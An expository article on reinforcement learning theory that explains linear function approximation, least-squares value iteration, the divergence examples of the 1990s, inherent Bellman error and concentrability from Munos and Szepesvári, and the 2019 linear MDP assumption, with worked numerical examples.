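# Linear Markov decision processes and low inherent Bellman error in reinforcement learning

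## Markov decision processes, value functions and linear features

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner takes a sequence of actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and tries to collect as much total reward as possible. It is not given the rules of its environment beforehand, so it has to estimate the long-run value of its actions from experience. If the environment has few states, the learner can keep a table with one value per state and action. Most environments of interest have far too many states for that, so the learner needs a formula that generalizes from one state to others. The simplest is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. How much data the learner needs depends on how the features fit the environment, and theorists have mostly worked with two assumptions about that fit. The first is the linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition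 probabilities are linear in the features. The second is low inherent Bellman error, which requires only that one step of dynamic programming turn a linear value function into a nearly linear one.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the finite-horizon version, the learner plays episodes of H steps. At step h it observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the distribution Pₕ(·|s,a). Rewards and transition probabilities may change with h. A policy π assigns an action to every state and step.

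Two functions measure how good a policy π is. The value function V^πₕ(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode when the learner starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q^πₕ(s,a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and then follows π. V∗ and Q∗ are these functions for the best policy. Unless another scale is given for a result, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and H.

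The Bellman backup 𝒯ₕ takes a Q-function for the next step and returns one for the current step:

(𝒯ₕQ)(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(·|s,a).

The optimal Q-function satisfies Q∗ₕ = 𝒯ₕQ∗ₕ₊₁, where Q∗ is zero after the last step. Value iteration starts from that zero and computes Q∗ₕ by applying the backup 𝒯ₕ for h = H, H−1, …, 1. The best policy chooses the action with the highest Q∗ₕ in each state.

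A two-step example shows the order of the computation. The learner starts in state s and can go left or right.

| Step | State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | reward 0.5, then x | reward 0, then y with probability 0.8 or x with probability 0.2 |
| 2 | x | reward 0.1 | reward 0.3 |
| 2 | y | reward 1 | reward 0.4 |

Value iteration begins at step 2, the last step, where the Q-values equal the rewards. The better action is worth 0.3 in x and 1 in y. At step 1, going left is worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and going right is worth 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The best policy therefore goes right, giving up the immediate reward of 0.5, and V∗₁(s) = 0.86.

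### Regret, sample complexity and the limit of tables

Value iteration needs the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learner does not have. There are two standard ways to score a learner that must find them out. Regret is the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V∗₁(s₁ᵏ) − V^πᵏ₁(s₁ᵏ) ],

where πᵏ is the policy it plays in episode k and s₁ᵏ the state in which that episode starts. A learner that always went left in the example would earn 0.6 per episode and lose 0.26 each time, so its regret would grow in proportion to K. Good algorithms have regret that grows like √K. The total number of steps is T = KH.

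Sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs before it can output, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Reward collected during learning does not count. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, show how to convert between regret and sample complexity. If a learner's regret over K episodes is at most C√K, it can output one of its K policies chosen uniformly at random. The average shortfall of this policy is at most C/√K, and with probability at least 2/3 its actual shortfall is no more than three times that bound, so about 9C²/ε² episodes suffice. Converting in the other direction gives a regret bound worse than √T, because a learner that first finds an ε-optimal policy from order 1/ε² samples and then plays it for the remaining steps gets regret of order T^(2/3).

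For MDPs with S states, A actions and no further structure, the best possible regret grows as √(H²SAT). Jin and colleagues sketched the lower bound, and Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved it in full with a family of MDPs that amount to a multi-armed bandit problem. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree to a leaf, takes an action there, and lands in a good state or a bad one with probability ½ each. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for on the order of H steps, and the bad state gives none. Exactly one combination of leaving time, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state to ½ + ε′.

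There are about HSA combinations, and trying one gives no information about the others. Detecting an advantage of ε′ takes around 1/ε′² tries per combination. If ε′ is about √(HSA/K), then K episodes are too few to find the right combination, and the learner loses about Hε′ in most episodes. The total loss is KH√(HSA/K) = √(H³SAK), which equals √(H²SAT).

Algorithms reach this limit, and no better method could remove the dependence on S. UCBVI (2017) matched the bound up to logarithmic factors, but only for K above roughly S³AH³. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, matched it for every K, again up to logarithmic factors, and obtained an ε-optimal policy after about SAH³/ε² episodes. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the logarithmic factors from the expected regret when K is large.

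The power of H in such bounds depends on the notation and the assumptions. Domingues and colleagues write T for the number of episodes, so their √(H³SAT) equals √(H²SAT) here. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool data across steps, and the lower bound drops by a factor of √H. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) adds a cap on the total reward of an episode, and the benchmark becomes √(SAK), which does not depend on H.

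None of these conventions changes the factor S, and the problem is that S can be enormous. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, put the number of states in the video game Tetris above 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A tabular learner would need more episodes than that. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, counts around 10^60,000 possible frames in Atari games. With this many states, a learner never sees most of them.

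### Linear features and ridge regression

A feature map φ turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, usually scaled to length at most 1. The learner then restricts itself to Q-functions of the form

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a),

with a separate weight vector θₕ for each step. It knows φ and has to learn the weights. For Tetris, Osband and colleagues used 22 features: the column heights, the differences between them, the maximum height, the number of holes and a constant. A position that no game has ever produced still has these 22 numbers, and hence a predicted value. Tables are a special case. As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out, giving each state-action pair its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, recovers the table with d = SA.

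Ridge regression fits the weights. Given n observed feature vectors φᵢ and a target number yᵢ for each, it chooses the θ that minimises Σᵢ(φᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖², where the small positive constant λ keeps the weights from exploding when data are scarce. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

The d-by-d matrix Λ records which directions in feature space the data have covered, and φᵀΛ⁻¹φ measures the remaining uncertainty in direction φ. In the tabular case, Λ is diagonal, its entries are visit counts plus λ, and φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 1/(count + λ). Jin, Wang and colleagues likewise interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) in the general case as the effective number of samples along φ.

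Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the learner has seen only the vector (1, 0), ninety-nine times. Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is 0.01 for any pair with features (1, 0), including pairs the learner has never visited. It is 1 for (0, 1) and about 0.64 for the mixed vector (0.6, 0.8), whose larger component is in the direction with no data.

Standard regression error formulas assume that the inputs are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, earlier outcomes influence later actions, and so which φᵢ appear. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that holds despite this dependence. If the average target is linear in φ, then with high probability, noise shifts the prediction φᵀθ̂ by at most a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) at all times simultaneously. The multiple grows only like √(d log n).

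They also restate an older argument about how often a learner can encounter an uncertain direction. With λ = 1, the sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over n observations, using the Λ from just before each one, is at most 2d log(1 + n/d). For 22 features and a million observations, this bound is about 470, or less than 0.0005 per observation on average. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is the main reason to hope that d can replace SA.

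### Least-squares value iteration

Least-squares value iteration (LSVI) is value iteration with each exact backup replaced by a ridge regression. It takes a set of observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and works backwards through the episode:

1. Set θ̂ at step H+1 to zero.
2. For h = H, H−1, …, 1, give each transition observed at step h the target yᵢ = rᵢ + max over a′ of φ(sᵢ′,a′)ᵀθ̂ₕ₊₁.
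3. Run ridge regression of these targets on the features φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) to get θ̂ₕ, then move to the previous step.

The resulting policy picks the action with the largest φ(s,a)ᵀθ̂ₕ. In the two-step example, with accurate values at step 2, a transition that goes right from s has target 1 if it lands in y and 0.3 if it lands in x. Regression averages these targets, and with enough transitions the average is close to the backup of 0.86. The algorithm loops over observed transitions rather than states, and it needs no model of the transition probabilities.

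*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes LSVI as perhaps the simplest algorithm that learns a value function, and most of the popular ones as variations on it. LSVI can also work on problems where storing values in a table is infeasible. Osband and colleagues ran LSVI and a randomised variant on Tetris from scratch, using the 22 features, and reached final scores of roughly 3,500 and 4,500 cleared rows respectively. The best earlier result with the same features was 3,183, from a method that needed a policy already able to score. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee similar performance on other games.

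### Where the data come from

LSVI accepts transitions from any source, but the source determines which feature directions Λ covers.

In online play the learner cannot choose its starting state and observes only the states its own actions reach. It therefore has to explore, but adding random actions to an otherwise greedy policy can fail badly. Osband and colleagues built a chain of 50 states in which the only reward is at the far end and the learner must choose "right" at every step to have a chance of reaching it. Random actions would need at least 10¹⁵ episodes. Their randomised LSVI, which perturbs the estimated weights instead of the actions, learned the best policy in about 500 episodes, using ten features whose linear combinations included Q∗.

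A generative model is a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state-action pair the learner queries. It removes the need to explore, since the learner can query whichever feature directions it likes. Jamieson's lectures give a result from the theory of experimental design that there is a set of at most d(d+1)/2 pairs for which about n queries, suitably spread over the set, bring φᵀΛ⁻¹φ down to d/n or less for every pair in the MDP. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that the tabular requirement of about SAH⁴/ε² transitions cannot be improved even with a generative model.

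The third possibility is a fixed dataset, collected earlier by some other policy, with no further interaction. Success then depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states, actions or feature directions that a good policy would visit. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this coverage as inherited, because the learner can be cautious about gaps but cannot fill them. If the data contain nothing in some direction, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ stays at its starting value there, however long the computation runs.

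### When the targets stop being linear

In a single regression with a linear target, good coverage and a number of samples proportional to d are enough to estimate the target accurately. But LSVI is a chain of regressions, as Brantley and Kakade stress in *RL with Linear Features*, and the target at step h depends on the learner's own estimate at step h+1. Even if Q∗ is exactly linear in φ, the backup of a slightly wrong estimate may not be linear.

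The two-step example shows this. Use a single feature equal to the true value, φ(s,a) = Q∗ₕ(s,a), so that Q∗ is linear with weight 1 at both steps. Suppose noise makes the estimated step-2 weight 1.1. The average target at s is then 0.5 + 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.83 for going left and 1.1 × 0.86 = 0.946 for going right, while the corresponding features are 0.8 and 0.86. Fitting the left target requires a weight of 1.0375 and fitting the right one requires 1.1, so no single weight fits both, and more data at step 1 will not help.

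The discrepancy is harmless over two steps, but over H steps each regression inherits the error of the regression for the following step. Brantley and Kakade warn that the accumulated error can grow exponentially with H. A learner with d features may then need as much data as if it had no features. The question is which assumptions on φ prevent this, so that the number of samples depends on d and H rather than on the number of states.

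## 1995 to 2008: divergence with linear features and the first definition of inherent Bellman error

Researchers in the 1990s had already found that errors can compound in value iteration without any estimation noise. The weights can diverge to infinity even when the learner knows the MDP, computes every backup exactly and uses a linear class that contains the true value function.

These examples use MDPs that run forever. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. There is then a single optimal value function V∗, and the Bellman backup, written for state values, is

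(𝒯V)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

With rewards between 0 and 1, values are at most 1/(1−γ), which corresponds to H in the episodic setting. Repeatedly applying 𝒯 to any starting function produces functions that converge to V∗, because each application multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ.

### A two-state example

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example with two states and one feature where this goes wrong. State x₁ always leads to x₂, and x₂ always leads back to itself. There are no actions to choose between and every reward is zero, so V∗ is zero in both states. The feature equals 1 in x₁ and 2 in x₂. A weight w therefore gives the estimates w and 2w, and w = 0 represents V∗ exactly.

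Suppose the current weight is w. Both states lead to x₂, whose estimated value is 2w, so the exact backup is 2γw in both. Least squares then looks for the new weight w′ that minimises

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, or w′ = (6γ/5)w. If γ is above 5/6, the factor 6γ/5 exceeds 1 and any nonzero starting weight grows without limit. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.08, and a weight of 1 becomes about 2,200 after a hundred rounds.

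The first of those rounds looks like this:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with w = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After the exact backup | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After the least-squares fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

The backup reduces the largest error, but no multiple of (1, 2) equals (1.8, 1.8), and the least-squares fit puts x₂ higher than it was at the start. The backup never increases the largest error but can increase the sum of squared errors, while least squares never increases the sum of squared errors but can increase the largest error.

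The same arithmetic produces the exponential growth in H that Brantley and Kakade warn about. Without discounting, the error is multiplied by 1.2 with each step back from the end, so an error of 0.01 in the last step's weight becomes an error of about 90 in the weight fifty steps earlier.

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) had given a similar example with more states and more weights. It too has zero rewards and a linear class that contains V∗, and its weights diverge even if every state gets one exact backup per sweep. The weights can also converge to a poor approximation when a close one exists, as in an example by Bertsekas that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite.

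### Two early remedies

One way to avoid this divergence is to weight the states differently in the fit. If x₁ has weight q and x₂ has weight 1−q, the update in the two-state example becomes w′ = γw · 2(2−q)/(4−3q). Equal weights give the earlier factor of 1.2γ. A process that follows these transitions stays in x₂ after the first step, so weighting the states by how often the process visits them in the long run gives q = 0. The update is then w′ = γw, which converges to the right answer.

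Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates values from observed transitions, converges with linear features if the learner samples states at their long-run frequencies. It can diverge if the sampling ignores the dynamics. The result helps most when the only task is to evaluate a fixed policy, because a learner still looking for the best policy does not know how often that policy visits each state.

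Restricting the fitting method can also prevent divergence. In their 1996 paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy divided the states into groups and gave each group one weight. Averaging within groups cannot increase the largest difference between two functions, so a backup followed by a fit still shrinks errors by a factor of γ. The final estimates are within e/(1−γ) of V∗, where e is the largest spread of true values inside any group. Gordon proved convergence for a wider family called averagers, which includes nearest-neighbour smoothing and some kinds of interpolation. Ordinary least squares on arbitrary features is not in this family, as the table above shows.

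### Fitted value iteration with a simulator

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, allowed least squares and looked instead for a property of the function class that rules out divergence. Munos had analysed known MDPs in papers from 2003 and 2005. Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, extended the analysis to an unknown MDP with a simulator. Their theorem already contained the inherent Bellman error as an unnamed condition.

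The algorithm needs a function class F, a distribution μ over states, and a generative model. Starting from some V₀ in F, it repeats three steps for J rounds:

1. Draw N states X₁, …, X_N from μ.
2. For each Xᵢ and each action, call the simulator M times. Average the reward plus γVₖ(next state) over the M calls, and take the largest of these averages over actions as the target for Xᵢ.
3. Let Vₖ₊₁ be the function in F that fits the N targets best, by least squares or by another power p of the error.

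The resulting policy is greedy with respect to the last function V_J. F may be linear in fixed features, but the analysis also covers neural networks and kernel methods.

The M repeated calls are needed because the maximum of noisy averages is too high on average. If two actions each give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, both are worth 0. But with M = 1, the larger of the two samples is +1 three times out of four, so the target averages 0.5. Sampling more states does not remove this bias, but raising M to 100 reduces it to about 0.06. The least-squares value iteration described earlier avoids this problem because it fits Q-functions and takes the maximum over the values of an estimate that is already fixed. Munos and Szepesvári suggested that switching to action values would remove the inefficiency.

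They also analysed a variant that needs fewer samples because it draws one set and reuses it in every round. Their bounds show that this reuse amplifies sampling errors only mildly, even though each fit depends on the same noise as the one before. The variant becomes the better choice as γ approaches 1 and the number of rounds grows.

### Measuring a class against its own backups

In ordinary regression, theorists measure the power of a class F by how well it approximates some fixed reference class G, such as all functions of a given smoothness:

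d(G, F) = sup over g in G of inf over f in F of ‖f − g‖.

This measure takes the distance from each target g to the closest function in F, then the largest such distance over all targets. The divergence examples show why it is the wrong measure here. The function to be learned in those examples, V∗, is in F, so its approximation error is zero, but the algorithm still fails. The algorithm regresses onto backups of its own estimates, which can be any functions in F, and never onto V∗ itself.

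Munos and Szepesvári therefore replaced G by the set of backups of functions in F:

d(𝒯F, F) = sup over g in F of inf over f in F of ‖f − 𝒯g‖.

They called this the inherent Bellman error of F. The norm ‖g‖ is the p-th root of the mean of |g(s)|ᵖ over states s drawn from μ, so p = 2 gives the root mean square. If the inherent Bellman error is zero, the backup of every function in F can be matched by a function in F, except possibly on a set of states with probability zero under μ.

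In the two-state example, the function with weight w has the backup (2γw, 2γw), and the closest function in the class is (1.2γw, 2.4γw). The two differ by 0.8γw in x₁ and 0.4γw in x₂. With μ uniform, the root-mean-square distance is about 0.63γ|w|. Since w can be any number, the supremum of this distance is infinite for every positive γ. The weights diverge only when γ is above 5/6, so an infinite inherent Bellman error suggests that the weights may diverge but does not prove it.

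The error vanishes if the feature equals 2 in both states. The class still has one weight and contains V∗ = 0, but the estimate is now 2w everywhere and its backup is 2γw everywhere, which the weight γw fits exactly. Each round therefore multiplies w by γ. Whether a class works depends on how it fits the transitions, and this cannot be determined from V∗ alone.

Adding a feature can increase the inherent Bellman error. In this MDP, the error is zero for the class that contains only the zero function, and adding the feature (1, 2) makes it infinite. Enlarging the class adds functions that can approximate backups, but it also adds backups to approximate. In regression, by contrast, enlarging F never worsens the approximation of a fixed G.

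Munos and Szepesvári identified a broad family of MDPs in which the error can be made small: those whose rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the current state. In these MDPs, the backup of any bounded function is smooth, even if the function itself is not, because the backup averages it over next states whose distribution changes smoothly. All the backups lie in one fixed class of smooth functions, which polynomials, wavelets and other standard families can approximate as closely as desired. The same argument applies to the linear MDP of 2019, with linear functions in place of smooth ones.

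However, an MDP can be smooth and still require many queries to solve. Chow and Tsitsiklis had proved in 1989 that if the state consists of D numbers between 0 and 1, some smooth MDPs require on the order of (1/ε)ᴰ queries for an accuracy of ε. With ten state variables and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion queries, up to constant factors.

### How errors accumulate

Round k adds an error εₖ, the difference between the exact backup 𝒯Vₖ and the fitted function Vₖ₊₁. Because every Vₖ belongs to F, the inherent Bellman error bounds the approximation part of εₖ in every round. The two-state example has no such bound, because the error added in each round is proportional to the current weight.

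Suppose first that each new error is at most ε in every state. The backup shrinks the old error by γ and the fit adds at most ε, so over many rounds the total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ). Acting on the final estimate costs more again. If the estimated values are off by up to e, the greedy policy can overrate one action by γe and underrate another by γe, and so lose 2γe at a single step. Over the whole discounted future that adds up to 2γe/(1−γ). Substituting e = ε/(1−γ) gives a loss of at most

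2γε/(1−γ)².

This bound was known before 2008, and no better bound holds in general. The multiplier is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 per round could thus lead to a loss of 1.8 when γ = 0.9, on a scale where values reach 10. That loss is large, but the multiplier grows only quadratically in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), whereas the error in the divergence examples grows without limit.

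Least squares controls the average error over μ, so it can leave a large error in a state that is rare under μ. Munos and Szepesvári therefore followed the errors state by state. They showed that V∗ − Vₖ₊₁ lies between two averages of V∗ − Vₖ, one over the next states under the best policy and the other over the next states under the current greedy policy, each multiplied by γ and shifted by εₖ. Applying these bounds round after round, they found that the error from round k affects the final policy with a discount of about γ^(J−k), averaged over the states that some sequence of policies reaches in J−k or more steps. Errors therefore matter only in states that some policy reaches, and they can do great harm in states that μ rarely produces but some policy visits often.

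### The 2008 bound

Let ρ be the distribution of the states in which the learner will start to use its policy. The main theorem states that for any ε and δ, with enough rounds and samples, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

‖V∗ − V^π‖ ≤ [2γ/(1−γ)²] · C^(1/p) · d(𝒯F, F) + ε.

Here π is the final greedy policy. The norm on the left averages over ρ, and the norm inside d(𝒯F, F) averages over μ. The factor C, called the concentrability coefficient, accounts for the mismatch between μ and the distribution of states that policies reach. The required numbers of states and simulator calls are polynomial in 1/ε, the largest value V_max and a measure of the size of F.

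A more detailed version splits ε into its parts. For a class with d linear features, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the terms are:

| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| [2γ/(1−γ)²] · C^(1/p) · d(𝒯F, F) | Backups fall outside F | A class that fits the MDP better |
| of order γᴶ · V_max | Value iteration stops after J rounds | More rounds |
| of order ((d+1)/N)^(1/(2p)) | Each fit uses only N states | More states |
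| of order (1/M)^(1/2) | The targets are noisy | More simulator calls per state and action |

The sampling terms depend on d instead of the number of states in the MDP. With p = 2 and the best split between N and M, the sampling error falls slowly, as n^(−1/6) in the total number of samples n, so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. The same proof technique gives a rate of n^(−1/4) for plain regression, where halving the error takes 16 times as many.

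Only the top row remains with unlimited data. The theorem also requires the functions in F to stay within V_max, which linear functions with unrestricted weights do not. Munos and Szepesvári proposed cutting values off at that level, but noted that finding the best fit among the cut-off functions is computationally hard even for linear features and least squares. As a practical alternative, they suggested fitting first and cutting off the values afterwards.

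They illustrated the trade-offs on a problem with a known solution. The state is a car's mileage, and in each period the owner either keeps the car, at a maintenance cost that rises with use, or pays to replace it. As the degree of the polynomials fitted to 100 states increased, the error in the value function first fell, then rose as the polynomials began to fit the noise. Using more samples reduced this overfitting. For the same total number of samples, reusing one set gave better results than drawing fresh ones. The test was easy, with one state variable and γ = 0.6, so it provides little evidence about problems with long horizons.

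Jamieson's *Fitted Q-Iteration* presents a finite-horizon form of the theorem for Q-functions learned from a fixed dataset. If εₕ is the root-mean-square regression error at step h, the policy loses at most 2√C · Σₕ εₕ. Errors then add up over the H steps instead of multiplying as they did in the two-state example.

### Concentrability

The coefficient C measures how strongly a sequence of policies can concentrate the learner on states that μ rarely produces. Start from ρ, follow any sequence of m policies for one step each, and compare the resulting distribution of states with μ. Let c(m) be the largest ratio of the two probabilities (or densities), over all states and all such sequences. Then

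C = (1−γ)² Σₘ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, ….

The weights add up to 1, so C is an average of the ratios c(m), with little weight on those for the distant future. Munos and Szepesvári also used a simpler and stricter condition, which requires the next-state distribution from any state to be at most a fixed multiple of μ. Every c(m) is then at most that multiple, and their bound on the loss holds for every starting state. In the car problem, the multiple is 5.

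In the two-state example with uniform μ, every path is in x₂ after one step, and μ gives x₂ probability ½. Every ratio is 2, so C = 2. The data are well spread, and the features alone cause the divergence.

The opposite case, good features with poor coverage, is more worrying for large problems. In an MDP with S states and uniform μ, C is at most S, so it is always finite. But if some sequence of policies can steer the learner into one particular state with certainty, the ratio for that number of steps equals S. C could therefore be enormous in a game with as many positions as Tetris, and with p = 2 the bound multiplies the inherent Bellman error by √C. Unless that error is exactly zero, the bound can again depend on the number of states, which linear features were supposed to prevent. Even when the error is zero, C affects how many samples the learner needs. Random transitions help because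 they stop any policy from steering precisely to one state. With deterministic transitions on a continuous state space, the stricter condition fails, though C can still be finite if ρ is spread out.

### What the simulator takes for granted

The user must choose μ, and a good choice covers every state that matters. Earlier authors had argued that μ should resemble the states that a near-optimal policy visits, but the purpose of the computation is to find such a policy. Munos and Szepesvári suggested gradually moving μ towards the states that the most recent policy reaches, but left the analysis of this idea to later work. They also left open whether the concentrability condition is necessary.

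Drawing states from μ requires a simulator that can start anywhere, so the theorem does not cover exploration. In the 50-state chain of Osband and colleagues, for example, a uniform μ places the learner at the rewarding far end in about one draw out of 50, so the learner does not have to find its way there. A small inherent Bellman error keeps the regressions accurate once the data exist, but an online learner also has to decide where to collect them. Theorists did not study that problem under this condition until 2020, when they used a finite-horizon version of the definition.

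## 2019: linear MDPs and what they assume

The theorem of Munos and Szepesvári is useful only if the inherent Bellman error is small, and they left it to the user to find features for which it is. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the features, so the inherent Bellman error of the linear functions is exactly zero. The earlier divergence examples satisfied realizability, which means that the target function lies in the chosen class. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that realizability is often not enough in reinforcement learning. The linear MDP assumption concerns the environment rather than one value function.

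### The definition

In their 2019 paper, Jin and colleagues define an MDP as linear in a known feature map φ if each step h has a vector θₕ of d numbers and a list μₕ of d signed measures over states such that, for every state s and action a,

Pₕ(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μₕ(·)⟩ and rₕ(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θₕ⟩.

A signed measure assigns a number, possibly negative, to each set of states. With finitely many states, μₕ is a table with a vector μₕ(s′) of d numbers for each next state s′, and the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′). The learner is given φ but not μₕ or θₕ. From here on, θₕ is the reward vector and w is the vector of weights of a Q-function.

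Every MDP with finitely many states and actions satisfies this definition for some φ. Tabular features have one coordinate for each state-action pair, so d = SA, and the definition holds when the (s,a) coordinate of μₕ is the distribution Pₕ(·|s,a) and the (s,a) coordinate of θₕ is the reward rₕ(s,a). The assumption is therefore a meaningful restriction only when d is much smaller than SA.

The definition also requires feature vectors to have length at most 1, and both θₕ and μₕ(𝒮), the sum of μₕ(s′) over the set 𝒮 of all states, to have length at most √d. The limit √d is just large enough for the tabular case, where μₕ(𝒮) is a vector of d ones.

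### Why every backup is linear

Let V be any bounded function of the next state. Its expected value after taking action a in state s is

E[V(s′)] = Σ φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′) V(s′) = φ(s,a)ᵀ [ Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′) ], summed over s′.

The bracket on the right is a vector of d numbers that does not depend on s or a. Adding the reward gives

rₕ(s,a) + E[V(s′)] = φ(s,a)ᵀw, with w = θₕ + Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′).

If there are infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.

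The proof does not depend on the form of V. The backup of a Q-function takes V(s′) to be the maximum of Q(s′,a′) over a′, so it is linear in φ whether or not Q is. The inherent Bellman error of the linear functions is therefore zero, a property known as linear Bellman completeness. In *Linear MDPs*, Brantley and Kakade describe the linear MDP as a strong form of completeness, because ordinary completeness concerns only the backups of functions inside the class. The extra strength matters for exploration, where algorithms often add a bonus to the estimated value and cap the result at H. This makes V far from linear, but its backup is still exactly linear.

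In a linear MDP, the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ (Jin and colleagues, Proposition 2.3). This follows from setting V to the policy's value function V^π at step h+1, and it holds even when the policy and V^π vary irregularly across states.

The weights also stay bounded if the length of Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′) is at most √d times the largest absolute value of V, which is how Brantley and Kakade state the condition. With values between 0 and H, the length of w is then at most √d + H√d, and so at most 2H√d. The limit on μₕ(𝒮) is not quite enough to show this, because the positive and negative parts of a signed measure can cancel in the total without cancelling in Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′).

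These facts remove the earlier difficulty with least-squares value iteration (LSVI). Even if the estimate for step h+1 is wrong, the average regression target at step h is still linear in φ, so one weight vector fits it at every state and action. Each fit adds only error from noise and limited data.

### A backup by hand

Suppose there are three possible next states, x, y and z, and two fixed distributions over them. Distribution A gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Distribution B gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Each state-action pair mixes A and B in its own proportions, and its feature vector φ(s,a) lists the two proportions. In the notation of the definition,

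μ(x) = (0.6, 0), μ(y) = (0.4, 0.5), μ(z) = (0, 0.5).

Let θ = (0.4, 0), so a pair that uses only A has a reward of 0.4 and a pair that uses only B has a reward of 0. Suppose several steps remain after this one, and the current estimates of the next-state values are V(x) = 2, V(y) = 1 and V(z) = 4.

The expected next value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 under A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 under B. The weight vector is therefore w = (0.4 + 1.6, 0 + 2.5) = (2, 2.5). The table lists the backups of three pairs, computed directly from their next-state probabilities without using w.

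| Features | Probabilities of x, y, z | Reward | Expected next value | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.42, 0.43, 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.12, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.08 | 2.32 | 2.40 |

The weights give the same answers as the direct calculation. For the middle row, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 2.15. If the estimate of V(z) drops from 4 to 0, the weights become (2, 0.5) and the middle backup becomes 1.55, which again matches. The two calculations would agree for any other three values. Two weights would still describe every backup if the MDP had a billion state-action pairs.

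### Antecedents

Jin and colleagues cite two older papers for the assumption, although both are about linear value functions, not linear transitions. One of them, *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning* (Bradtke and Barto, 1996), introduced a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning and proved that it converges when the value estimate is linear in the weights.

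Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved convergence for a variant of Q-learning, a method that updates its estimate of Q∗ after each observed transition. They restricted the features instead of assuming linear structure in the transitions. Each feature must reach an absolute value of 1 at some state-action pair, and the absolute values of all features must sum to at most 1 at every pair. The method fits each weight to the backup at the pair where its feature peaks. In the two-state example that diverged under least squares, rescaling the feature from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1) meets these conditions. The weight then follows the backup in x₂ alone, so each round multiplies it by γ and it converges to the correct value of zero. The theorem does not give how many samples are needed, and it covers only data from a fixed policy that keeps trying every action.

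Yang and Wang (2019) presented the linear transition model, with bounds on sample complexity, in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*. They studied discounted MDPs with a generative model. They did not require the rewards to be linear, so each Q-function is the reward plus a linear term. Their model includes as a special case soft state aggregation, an idea from the 1990s in which each state is a mixture of a few hidden "meta-states".

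Their basic algorithm picks d representative pairs with linearly independent features. In each round, it samples next states from the simulator at those pairs only, averages the current value estimates of the next states for each pair, and solves d linear equations for the d weights. In the example above, the backups 2.15 and 2.40 at the two mixed pairs determine w = (2, 2.5), which gives the backup at every other pair.

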